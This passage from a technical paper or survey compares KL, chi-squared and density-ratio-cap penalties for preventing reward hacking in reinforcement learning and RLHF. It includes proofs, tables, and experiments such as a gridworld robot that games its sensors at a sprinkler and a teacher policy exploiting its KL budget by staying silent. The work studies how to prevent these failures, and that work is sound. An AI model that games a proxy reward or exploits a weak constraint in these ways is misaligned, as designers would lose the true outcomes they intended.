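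Laidlaw and colleagues make a given penalty fail by moving the discount factor closer to 1. Let the reference policy leave the good state with probability $1-\gamma$ and the altered policy leave it with probability $2(1-\gamma)$. The table compares three discount factors, again with $r=0.5$ and with start probabilities that keep the reference policy's share of time in each state the same.

| Discount factor | Proxy gain | Average action KL | Weight needed to cancel the gain | Average action KL divided by $1-\gamma$ | Penalty from Theorem 5.1 |
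|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.0038 | 21 | 0.038 | 0.155 |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.00033 | 254 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.000032 | 2,584 | 0.032 | 0.144 |

The longer the agent acts, the smaller the change per step needed to move it from the good state to the bad one. The proxy gain is at least $(1-r)/8$ for every discount factor of 0.5 or more, while the average action divergence can be arbitrarily small. For any $f$ and $g$ the designer chooses, the penalty is therefore smaller than the gain at some discount factor.

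The order of these choices limits what the theorem shows. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it in their main text as showing that almost no form of action-level regularisation can bound the improvement in true reward. But a designer normally knows the discount factor before choosing the penalty. In the fifth column of the table, which divides the average by $1-\gamma$, the divergence hardly changes as the horizon grows. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ turns the average over time into a discounted sum,

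$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

and this sum is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the occupancy measures.

To prove this, let $K$ be the KL divergence between the state-action occupancy measures, $S$ the divergence between the state distributions, and $A$ the average action KL. As shown in the introduction, $K=A+S$ by the chain rule for KL divergence. A policy's state distribution is a mixture of the start distribution, with weight $1-\gamma$, and the distribution of the next state after a state-action pair drawn from the occupancy measure, with weight $\gamma$.

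The start distribution is the same for both policies, so its part contributes no divergence. KL divergence is convex, which means that mixing distributions in equal proportions cannot produce more divergence than the weighted average of the parts. And one step of the same random environment cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Together these facts give $S\le\gamma K$. Then $K\le A+\gamma K$, and so

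$$K\;\le\;\frac{A}{1-\gamma}.$$

Moulin and Neu prove this inequality in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) while analysing a learning algorithm. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) repeats its main step, $S\le\gamma K$. In the four-state example at a discount factor of 0.99, $K$ is 0.014 and the limit is 0.033. In the two-state on-ramp from the introduction, $K$ is 0.56 and the limit is 0.71.

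### A guarantee from actions alone

With one further assumption, a penalty on actions can rule out reward hacking. Suppose that the proxy and true rewards never differ by more than some constant $c$. The gain in true return is the gain in proxy return minus the change in the average of $\tilde R-R$. That change is at most $c$ times the sum of absolute differences between the occupancy measures. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the sum to $\sqrt{2K}$. Since $K\le A/(1-\gamma)$,

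$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\;\ge\;J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)-c\sqrt{\frac{2A}{1-\gamma}}.$$

A policy that maximises the right-hand side cannot have a lower true return than the reference policy, for the same reason as in Theorem 5.1. This does not contradict Theorem A.5, because the penalty now contains the discount factor. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a closely related bound on the difference between two policies' returns, in terms of the largest possible reward times the square root of the occupancy KL.

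The assumption about $c$ comes from robust reinforcement learning, and many realistic cases of reward hacking violate it. The penalty is also severe. In the four-state example, $c$ is 2 and the altered policy would receive a penalty of 0.51, about three and a half times the penalty from Theorem 5.1.

Theory for ordinary reinforcement learning had already run into the same factor. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to guarantee that each training update would not make a policy much worse or break its safety limits. They proved that for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

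$$\sum_s\big|\mu_{\pi'}(s)-\mu_\pi(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. When the two policies choose different actions, they may end up in different states at the next step. In the worst case the difference never wears off, so it affects the remaining $1/(1-\gamma)$ or so steps that count. In the four-state example the left side is 0.083 and the right side is 0.25.

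Achiam and colleagues found that a penalty with the theoretically correct weight would be too strict for discount factors close to 1, so training would take very small steps. They replaced it with a fixed limit on the average action KL per update. Their method therefore kept a theoretical guarantee, but the guarantee weakens rapidly as the horizon grows.

The discount factor is only a rough guide to how long the effects of a changed action last. *ACPO* (2023) gives a version of the lemma for problems without discounting, and its factor depends on the expected number of steps the agent needs to reach a typical state. In an environment that soon returns to normal after any action, small differences in behaviour cannot accumulate for long, so a much smaller factor is enough. The four-state example is at the other extreme, because the agent never returns from the bad state.

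Whether a training objective already includes the horizon factor depends on how often the reward arrives. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate changing websites, includes a formal model that defines an episode's return as the sum over all its steps of the reward minus a weighted log ratio of action probabilities. If there is a reward at every step, summing both terms gives the same trade-off as averaging both, and the warning in Theorem A.5 applies. If the only reward comes at the end, for completing the task, the penalty is summed over the whole episode but weighed against a single reward, and it grows with the length of the episode as the bound requires. RLHF usually works this second way, with one score per response and a log ratio summed over all its tokens (the words and word fragments a language model produces one at a time).

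### What a limit on KL leaves open

Even an exact limit on occupancy KL does not give the guarantee of Theorem 5.1, which needs a limit on chi-squared. Chi-squared can be enormous even when KL is small, because the logarithm in KL shrinks large density ratios. Limiting chi-squared does limit KL, since *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) proves that KL is at most (1 + chi-squared)/2.

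For example, suppose the reference policy causes an accident in one in 100 million steps, and an accident has a true reward 5,000 standard deviations below average. The proxy matches the true reward except that it scores accidents as ordinary steps. Accidents account for a quarter of the variance of the true reward, so the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.87. Now suppose the learned policy spends 1% of its time in accidents and otherwise behaves as before. The occupancy KL is only 0.13, but true return falls by 50 standard deviations.

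In this example, the square root of chi-squared is 100 and the penalty from Theorem 5.1 is 50 standard deviations of the proxy, which is larger than any plausible proxy gain. The guarantee in the previous section would also work, but only if the designer knew in advance that the proxy could be wrong by 5,000 standard deviations.

### When actions and occupancy give the same penalty

The inequality $K\le A/(1-\gamma)$ becomes an equality in some environments. The simplest is the single-step case from the introduction, in which a language model's whole response counts as one action and $\gamma=0$. If the prompt $s$ arrives with probability $\mu_0(s)$, the density ratio is

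$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}=\frac{\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu_0(s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

An f-divergence depends only on this ratio and the reference distribution, so occupancy and action-level penalties are equal for KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence (Laidlaw et al., Lemma A.6).

Language models actually generate a response token by token, and it is possible to treat each token as a separate action. The state is then the prompt and all the tokens so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the probability of being in state $s_t$ at time $t$ and then choosing $a_t$ is the product of the probabilities of all the choices that produced the text. The density ratio is therefore also a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

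$$\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)}=\sum_{i=0}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

The factors $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ in the occupancy measures cancel, because the length of the text fixes $t$. Averaging the $i$-th term of the sum over texts from the learned policy gives the expected action KL at step $i$. That term appears in the sum for every later time $t\ge i$ as well, with total weight $\sum_{t\ge i}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t=\gamma^i$. Adding up over all steps gives

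$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_i)\big)\right]=\frac{A}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is Lemma A.7. For a fixed discount factor, the two penalties differ only by a constant factor, which a designer can absorb into the weight.

The lemma is specific to KL, because only the logarithm turns the product into a sum. With chi-squared divergence, the quantity that multiplies across tokens is one plus the divergence. If each of 100 tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 0.05 whatever text precedes it, the divergence between whole responses is $1.05^{100}-1$, or about 130, while the per-token divergences add up to only 5. Adding up chi-squared penalties on tokens therefore does not give a chi-squared penalty on whole responses.

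The equality also means that penalising occupancy instead of actions cannot fix a weakness of KL in text generation that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The usual reference policy for a language model predicts human text, which is different from being a trusted person who writes it. They prove that when the reference policy is an idealised Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, a KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. They say the systems of 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the failure could matter in practice.

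### Conversations, tools and other random environments

Laidlaw and colleagues state Lemma A.7 for environments with a single start state and no randomness. They expect the two penalties to diverge once language models train on long conversations or with tools. User replies and web search results are random, but a small extension of the argument above shows that randomness alone does not make the penalties differ.

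Let the state be the full history $h_t$, meaning the prompt, every action so far, and every reply $o_i$ from the environment. The probability of a history under a policy is

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(h_t)=\mu_0(h_0)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid h_i)\;p(o_{i+1}\mid h_i,a_i).$$

The factors $\mu_0$ and $p$ belong to the environment, so they are the same for every policy. They cancel from the density ratio, which leaves the same product of action probabilities as before. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of action KLs in any environment, deterministic or stochastic, provided the state records the full history.

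The pieces of this argument appear in the imitation learning literature. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) gives the cancellation for a single transition, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) writes the undiscounted KL divergence between whole histories as a sum of expected one-step divergences.

For a language model that keeps its whole transcript in view, a KL penalty on tokens is therefore still an occupancy penalty when the transcript includes search results and users' replies. This holds even when a tool's output depends on hidden facts, such as the contents of files the model has not opened, because the probability of the tool's next output, given the whole transcript, is the same for both policies.

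The two penalties differ when different histories lead to the same state. Suppose a delivery robot repeatedly reaches a fork where two equally good routes rejoin a step later. The reference policy picks a route at random each time, and the learned policy always goes left. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of action KLs is about 35, because every choice at the fork adds to it. The occupancy KL over locations is only 0.69, and it stays there however long the robot works, because the share of time on each route does not depend on the number of trips.

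This is the practical argument for using occupancy penalties instead of action penalties scaled to the horizon. The scaled action penalty is large enough to limit drift, but it also gives the robot a penalty of 35 for a harmless habit. A fixed weight on the average action KL would make the penalty for the habit small, but as the four-state example showed, the penalty could then also be too small to prevent harmful drift. A penalty on the distribution of locations can tightly limit where the robot spends its time while leaving it more freedom in the order it visits those locations.

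For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to measure occupancy over versions of the codebase instead of transcripts. Many different sequences of edits and searches produce the same code, and merging them can only lower the KL divergence. But Theorem 5.1 requires the true reward to depend only on the states and actions that the occupancy measure counts. If the designers also care how the agent obtained the code, for example whether it copied the answers to a test, two agents can have identical occupancy over codebases, and so receive the same penalty, but have very different true returns.

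## How strongly to penalise rare behaviour: KL, chi-squared and caps on the density ratio

After choosing whether to compare action distributions or occupancy measures, a designer has to decide how heavily to penalise each departure from the reference policy. This decision matters most for behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. Let $u$ be the density of a state-action pair under the learned policy divided by its density under the reference policy, or the same ratio for a whole response if a language model answers in one step. KL divergence averages $\log u$ over the learned policy's behaviour, and chi-squared divergence averages $u-1$.

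| Density ratio $u$ | KL charge, $\log u$ | Chi-squared charge, $u-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 |

Laidlaw and colleagues plot the two charges against $\log u$. For large ratios, the KL curve is nearly a straight line while the chi-squared curve rises exponentially. (They add $1/u$ to both charges, which shifts each divergence by a constant and puts the lowest point of each curve at $u=1$.)

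Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in a state that the reference policy visits one time in a million, and otherwise matches the reference policy. The density ratio in that state is 10,000. The KL divergence is $0.01\log 10{,}000+0.99\log 0.99$, or 0.082, and the chi-squared divergence is $0.01\times 10{,}000+0.99\times 0.99-1$, or about 100. Now suppose a policy makes a more ordinary change, taking one of two familiar routes 70% of the time when the reference policy takes each half the time.

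| | 1% of time in a one-in-a-million state | Familiar route used 70% instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 100 | 0.16 |
| Largest density ratio | 10,000 | 1.4 |

The KL penalty is the same for both changes. Total variation is worse here because it penalises the change to the rare state less than the ordinary change. Cohen and colleagues defend KL with a similar result. They prove that under a limit on total variation, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything that the reference policy would never do.

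Chi-squared is also harder to estimate than KL because it is more sensitive to rare states. If a discriminator overestimates the log density ratio of the rare state by 1, the estimate of KL rises by 0.01, but the estimate of chi-squared rises from 100 to about 270.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The danger of KL's low penalty on rare behaviour depends on how wrong the proxy reward can be for that behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the reference policy produces very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution.

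If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To construct one, pick a threshold $t$ and a number $c$, and raise the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. Leave the relative frequencies above the threshold unchanged, and do the same below it. Everything above the threshold scores more than $t$, so the average rises by roughly $c$ or more. Write $\bar F(t)$ for the reference policy's probability of exceeding $t$. For large $t$ the cost is about

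$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}\;\le\;\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ is eventually smaller than $at$ for every $a>0$, so the KL penalty eventually falls below $ac$. Since $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the penalty goes to zero as $t$ grows. With an exponential tail, $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the logarithm equals $t$ and the penalty settles near $c$.

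The numbers below are for a proxy with $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=10$.

| Threshold $t$ | Learned policy's chance of exceeding it | Gain in proxy return | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is not heavy-tailed, its average approaches its value under the reference policy as KL goes to zero. If the true reward is normally distributed, its average can change by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. This limit is 0.024 at the highest threshold in the table, so the average true reward barely changes even though the proxy return has risen by 15.

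Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. True return stays about where it was, so this is not reward hacking as defined earlier. But a small KL also permits a large loss when the true reward has extremely low values, as in the accident example in the discussion of KL limits.

The construction also applies to language models, because a policy can reweight whole responses by their scores and then spread the change over the individual tokens. Replacing an action-level KL penalty with an occupancy KL penalty doesn't help.

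Chi-squared helps, as the last column shows. The gain in proxy return is at most the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so limiting chi-squared also limits the gain whenever the proxy's variance is finite. But it doesn't limit the gain for some heavier tails. If $\bar F(t)=t^{-1.5}$, the variance is infinite, and the same construction drives chi-squared to zero as well.

### Light tails and what the reward models showed

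KL does much better when the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are light-tailed and independent of each other. Under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the error's factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$, which shifts upwards as it would if the proxy had no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that when $V$ has no upper limit, its average then grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty.

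Independence is a strong assumption, and they give an example to show that a weaker one won't do. Let $V$ be standard normal. Let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true reward. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from responses with $V$ between −1 and 1, so selecting for them can never push the average of $V$ above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because a response with $V$ near 1 needs a smaller error to reach a high score.)

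Kwa and colleagues examined which kind of tail the rewards have in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model's own texts, but the chat model's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms) and would raise its average score by only 0.026. Keeping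 only the best-scoring one in 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary texts would give about the same KL and raise the score far more.

This is some evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these models, but it is weak evidence about the rewards in current training. Both models were small, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also point out that other researchers had found true quality falling under continued optimisation, which would not happen if the errors were both light-tailed and independent of true reward. They explain this by saying that errors and true reward depend on each other. If so, KL's small penalty on rare behaviour is only part of the problem, and RLHF must owe some of its success to something other than the KL penalty.

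The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the low-KL policies. With a fixed penalty weight, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both grow. They worry more about a fixed KL budget, because a policy can then raise its proxy return by making its rare hacks more extreme without making them more frequent.

Designers can remove the tail by bounding the proxy. For example, a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 for failing has no tail, so a small KL permits only a small proxy gain. The true reward can still have a tail, though. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its designers clipped its profits to a fixed range.

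### Chi-squared when the reward comes from limited data

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also arrives at chi-squared, but starts from a reward learned from a fixed set of $n$ human comparisons between responses from the reference policy. By the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as in Theorem 5.1, the learned reward's average error under another policy is at most about $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times its error under the reference policy. Chi-squared therefore measures how far one can trust the learned reward, which KL does not.

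The best policy's density ratio also differs greatly between the two penalties. Under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with reward, and can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$ if rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Under a penalty that includes chi-squared it is at most $1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

Huang and colleagues built this penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log u$ as the reward that the policy implicitly assigns to a response. Their variant, χPO, changes one line of code to use $\beta(u+\log u)$ instead. The added $u$ corresponds to the chi-squared penalty. They keep the logarithm because it stops probabilities from reaching zero, and their guarantee is the same however small the logarithm's weight.

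One of their examples has a single prompt and four possible responses. The table shows this example for $n=1{,}000$, with the policies each penalty produces at $\beta=0.05$.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | Probability with KL | Probability with χPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.994 |
| Rare and good | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
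| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 | 0.957 | 0.005 |
| Common and bad | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

With 1,000 comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The training algorithm then has no evidence about which of them is good, and the table shows a case where it treats the bad one as good. The KL policy puts almost all its probability on that bad response and gets a true return of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy and 0.50 for the χPO policy.

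Raising the KL weight to $\beta=0.15$ repairs most of the damage in this example, giving the KL policy a true return of 0.47. But Huang and colleagues report a more elaborate construction in which no KL weight works well.

The main theorem for χPO bounds the number of comparisons it needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the true return of any policy a designer might want to match. This number grows with $(1+\chi^2)/\epsilon^2$, where $\chi^2$ is that policy's divergence from the reference. For DPO, the number grows with the largest divergence of any policy the model could represent, even if the policy to match is close to the reference. However, the constants in the χPO theorem grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best penalty weight depends on quantities the designer doesn't know.

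The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among those the method can learn, so enough data would remove the error. Laidlaw and colleagues instead assume that the proxy would stay wrong however much data was collected on the reference policy's behaviour. Huang and colleagues study single responses and a fixed dataset, where actions and occupancy coincide. Both problems lead to chi-squared despite these differences, which is a reason to take it seriously, although both proofs rest on the same inequality.

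### A cap on the density ratio

Chi-squared limits only the average density ratio, so a policy can still have an enormous ratio in a state it seldom visits. A stricter rule caps the ratio everywhere. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that does this, called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes her example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash.

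As *When to use quantilization* defines it, a $q$-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their reference probabilities. Its density ratio is $1/q$ for actions in the top fraction and zero for all others. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm from action $a$ that the proxy leaves out. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,u(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

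The designer of a quantilizer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. No other policy with the same cap earns more proxy reward, because the quantilizer gives the actions with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows.

Suppose the reference policy is a human trader whose plans have normally distributed expected profits, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of \$1,000. One plan in 10 million crashes the market and does \$1 billion of harm, so the expected harm per plan is \$100.

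| Fraction $q$ | Expected profit | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | \$0 | \$100 | −\$100 |
| 0.2 | \$1,400 | \$500 | \$900 |
| 0.1 | \$1,760 | \$1,000 | \$760 |
| 0.01 | \$2,670 | \$10,000 | −\$7,330 |

Profit grows slowly as $q$ shrinks, while the possible harm grows in proportion to $1/q$. To choose $q$ well, the designer must estimate how much harm the reference policy already does, which is hard for rare disasters.

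The cap also makes the policy very unlikely to choose excellent plans that the reference policy almost never proposes. With $q=0.1$, a plan that the trader would propose once in a million times gets a probability of at most one in 100,000. In return, the cap protects against harm much better than a limit on KL does. In the earlier accident example, a policy with an occupancy KL of 0.13 lost 50 standard deviations of true return. The reference policy's expected harm from accidents in that example is 0.00005 standard deviations, so a cap of 100 on the density ratio would limit the loss from accidents to 0.005 standard deviations.

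The quantilizer has to choose among whole trajectories. If it picked from the better half of the actions at each of 20 steps, the density ratio for a whole trajectory could reach $2^{20}$, or about a million. Choosing among whole trajectories also caps every occupancy ratio at $1/q$, because the occupancy measure is an average over trajectories.

The bound covers only harms that the proxy leaves out. *When to use quantilization* points out that the guarantee is the best available if the proxy can overstate the true reward but never understate it. The justification is that people may forget to penalise some failures but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. If the proxy also leaves out benefits, the quantilizer can lose them all, because it never takes an action outside the top fraction.

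A very small $q$ can also add risk for no benefit. Kwa and colleagues analyse an agent that accepts only outcomes with a proxy reward above some threshold. This amounts to a quantilizer whose $q$ shrinks as the threshold rises. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to the reference policy's level as $q$ approaches zero.

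### When the reference policy is a learned imitation

All these penalties share a weakness that Cohen and colleagues found in KL. When the reference policy is a learned imitator of trusted demonstrators, a policy can stay close to the imitator and still do things the demonstrators would never do. Suppose the demonstrators never press a button, but the imitator has too little data to be sure of this and gives pressing it a probability of 0.1%. A policy that matches the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the demonstrators. Training the imitator reduces only the divergence of the demonstrators from the imitator, which here is about 0.001.

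A stricter divergence would not solve the problem, because it would use the same wrong probability. For example, a cap of 100 on the density ratio would let the policy press the button up to 10% of the time.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis that fits the data so far can be altered by adding the clause "if event $E$ happens, switch to seeking maximum reward" to its program. If $E$ has never happened, the altered hypothesis fits the data equally well. If the clause adds $\Delta$ bits, the altered hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. When $E$ occurs, a learned policy can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking, and its KL divergence from the imitator rises by a total of roughly $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues.

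More data on the demonstrators hardly helps, because it can't count against the clause until $E$ occurs. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

No real model is such an imitator, so they tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and a second policy, constrained by KL to stay close to Mixtral's predictions, played the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, scored by a small classifier. A fixed penalty weight was hard to tune, because the teacher either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty. They therefore capped the teacher's KL at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

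With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the imitator predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and in 85% with the 10-nat teacher. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat teacher was silent even more often, although its KL per token was lower.

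A budget of 10 nats is small per token, but it is enough to select the best one in 22,000 whole conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence, so they infer that the policy was further from real teachers than from the imitator. They did not measure this distance. They did only seven training runs and excluded one in which the teacher had learned too little. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking behaviour is generally simple, which their theorem requires.

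Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL but changing the reference policy to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so the KL divergence from the demonstrators can't exceed the KL divergence from the imitator. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that these requests become rare over time, but computing the imitator exactly is infeasible. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, though they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

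## Experiments in traffic, pandemic, insulin and gridworld simulators

The main controlled comparison of occupancy and action-level penalties comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained policies with both kinds in four simulators.

### Four tasks with known hacks

Pan and colleagues had set up the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks as tests of reward hacking, using simulators that other researchers had built. The fourth task is a version of a gridworld by Leike and colleagues (2017).

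| Task | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Hack that appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes | High average speed | Imitates a standard model of human driving | A car stops on the ramp |
| Pandemic | Few infections, low political cost | Leaves out the political cost | Imitates hand-written rules and real government strategies | Lockdown continues when infections are low |
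| Insulin | Low health risk | Low spending on insulin | Imitates a conventional insulin controller | The patient gets too little insulin |
| Gridworld | Watered tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered | Trained on the true reward, then makes 10% of its moves at random | The robot goes to the sprinkler instead of watering |

In the traffic task, both rewards also contain identical terms for acceleration and for the gaps between cars, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, so the proxy is wrong about only one of its three terms. In the pandemic task, the policy repeatedly chooses whether to tighten, keep or relax restrictions on a simulated population. The proxy weights infections at 10, the level of restrictions at 0.1 and abrupt changes at 0.01. The true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10. Because the proxy omits this term, a policy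 trained on it gains little reward by ending a lockdown.

In the gridworld, a robot earns true reward by watering tomatoes. A sprinkler stands at the end of a narrow corridor, and the robot's sensors show every tomato as watered when it is on that square. In their 2024 preprint, Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of this garden to compare two policies with the reference policy. One policy watered the tomatoes well, and the other went to the sprinkler. The sprinkler policy was closer to the reference when measured by the KL divergence between action choices, but the good policy was closer when measured by occupancy, because it and the reference policy both spent most of their time among the tomatoes.

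### From a discriminator to a penalty

ORPO repeats a short cycle. It runs the current policy and the reference policy in the simulator and collects the same number of trajectories from each. It then trains the discriminator on both sets of data. Since the discriminator's score $d(s,a)$ estimates the log density ratio, the average of $e^{d(s,a)}-1$ over the current policy's data estimates the chi-squared divergence. Call this estimate $\widehat{\chi^2}$. Finally, a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy using the adjusted reward

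$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\left(e^{d(s,a)}-1\right).$$

For a KL penalty, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda\, d(s,a)$ instead. For a penalty on states alone, the discriminator receives the state without the action.

Because of the exponential, training with the chi-squared version crashed unless Laidlaw and colleagues clipped the adjustment to a fixed range. Clipping also keeps the penalty finite for states that the reference policy never visits. In the pandemic task, the limit was 0.1 per step, slightly more than the proxy's standard deviation of 0.08. The researchers also discarded the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating the divergence.

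The experiments used both divergences on actions, on states and on state-action pairs. Each chi-squared penalty was tested at seven weights and each KL penalty at 13 or 14, covering at least a 10,000-fold range. With five runs at each setting, this comes to about 1,250 training runs. In traffic, pandemic and insulin, every run started from a copy of the reference policy. In the gridworld, the policy was trained from scratch.

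### Results at the best weight

The table gives the median true reward across five runs, at the weight that worked best for each penalty. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
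| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.47 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.3 | 9.07 |
| KL on state-action pairs | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 |
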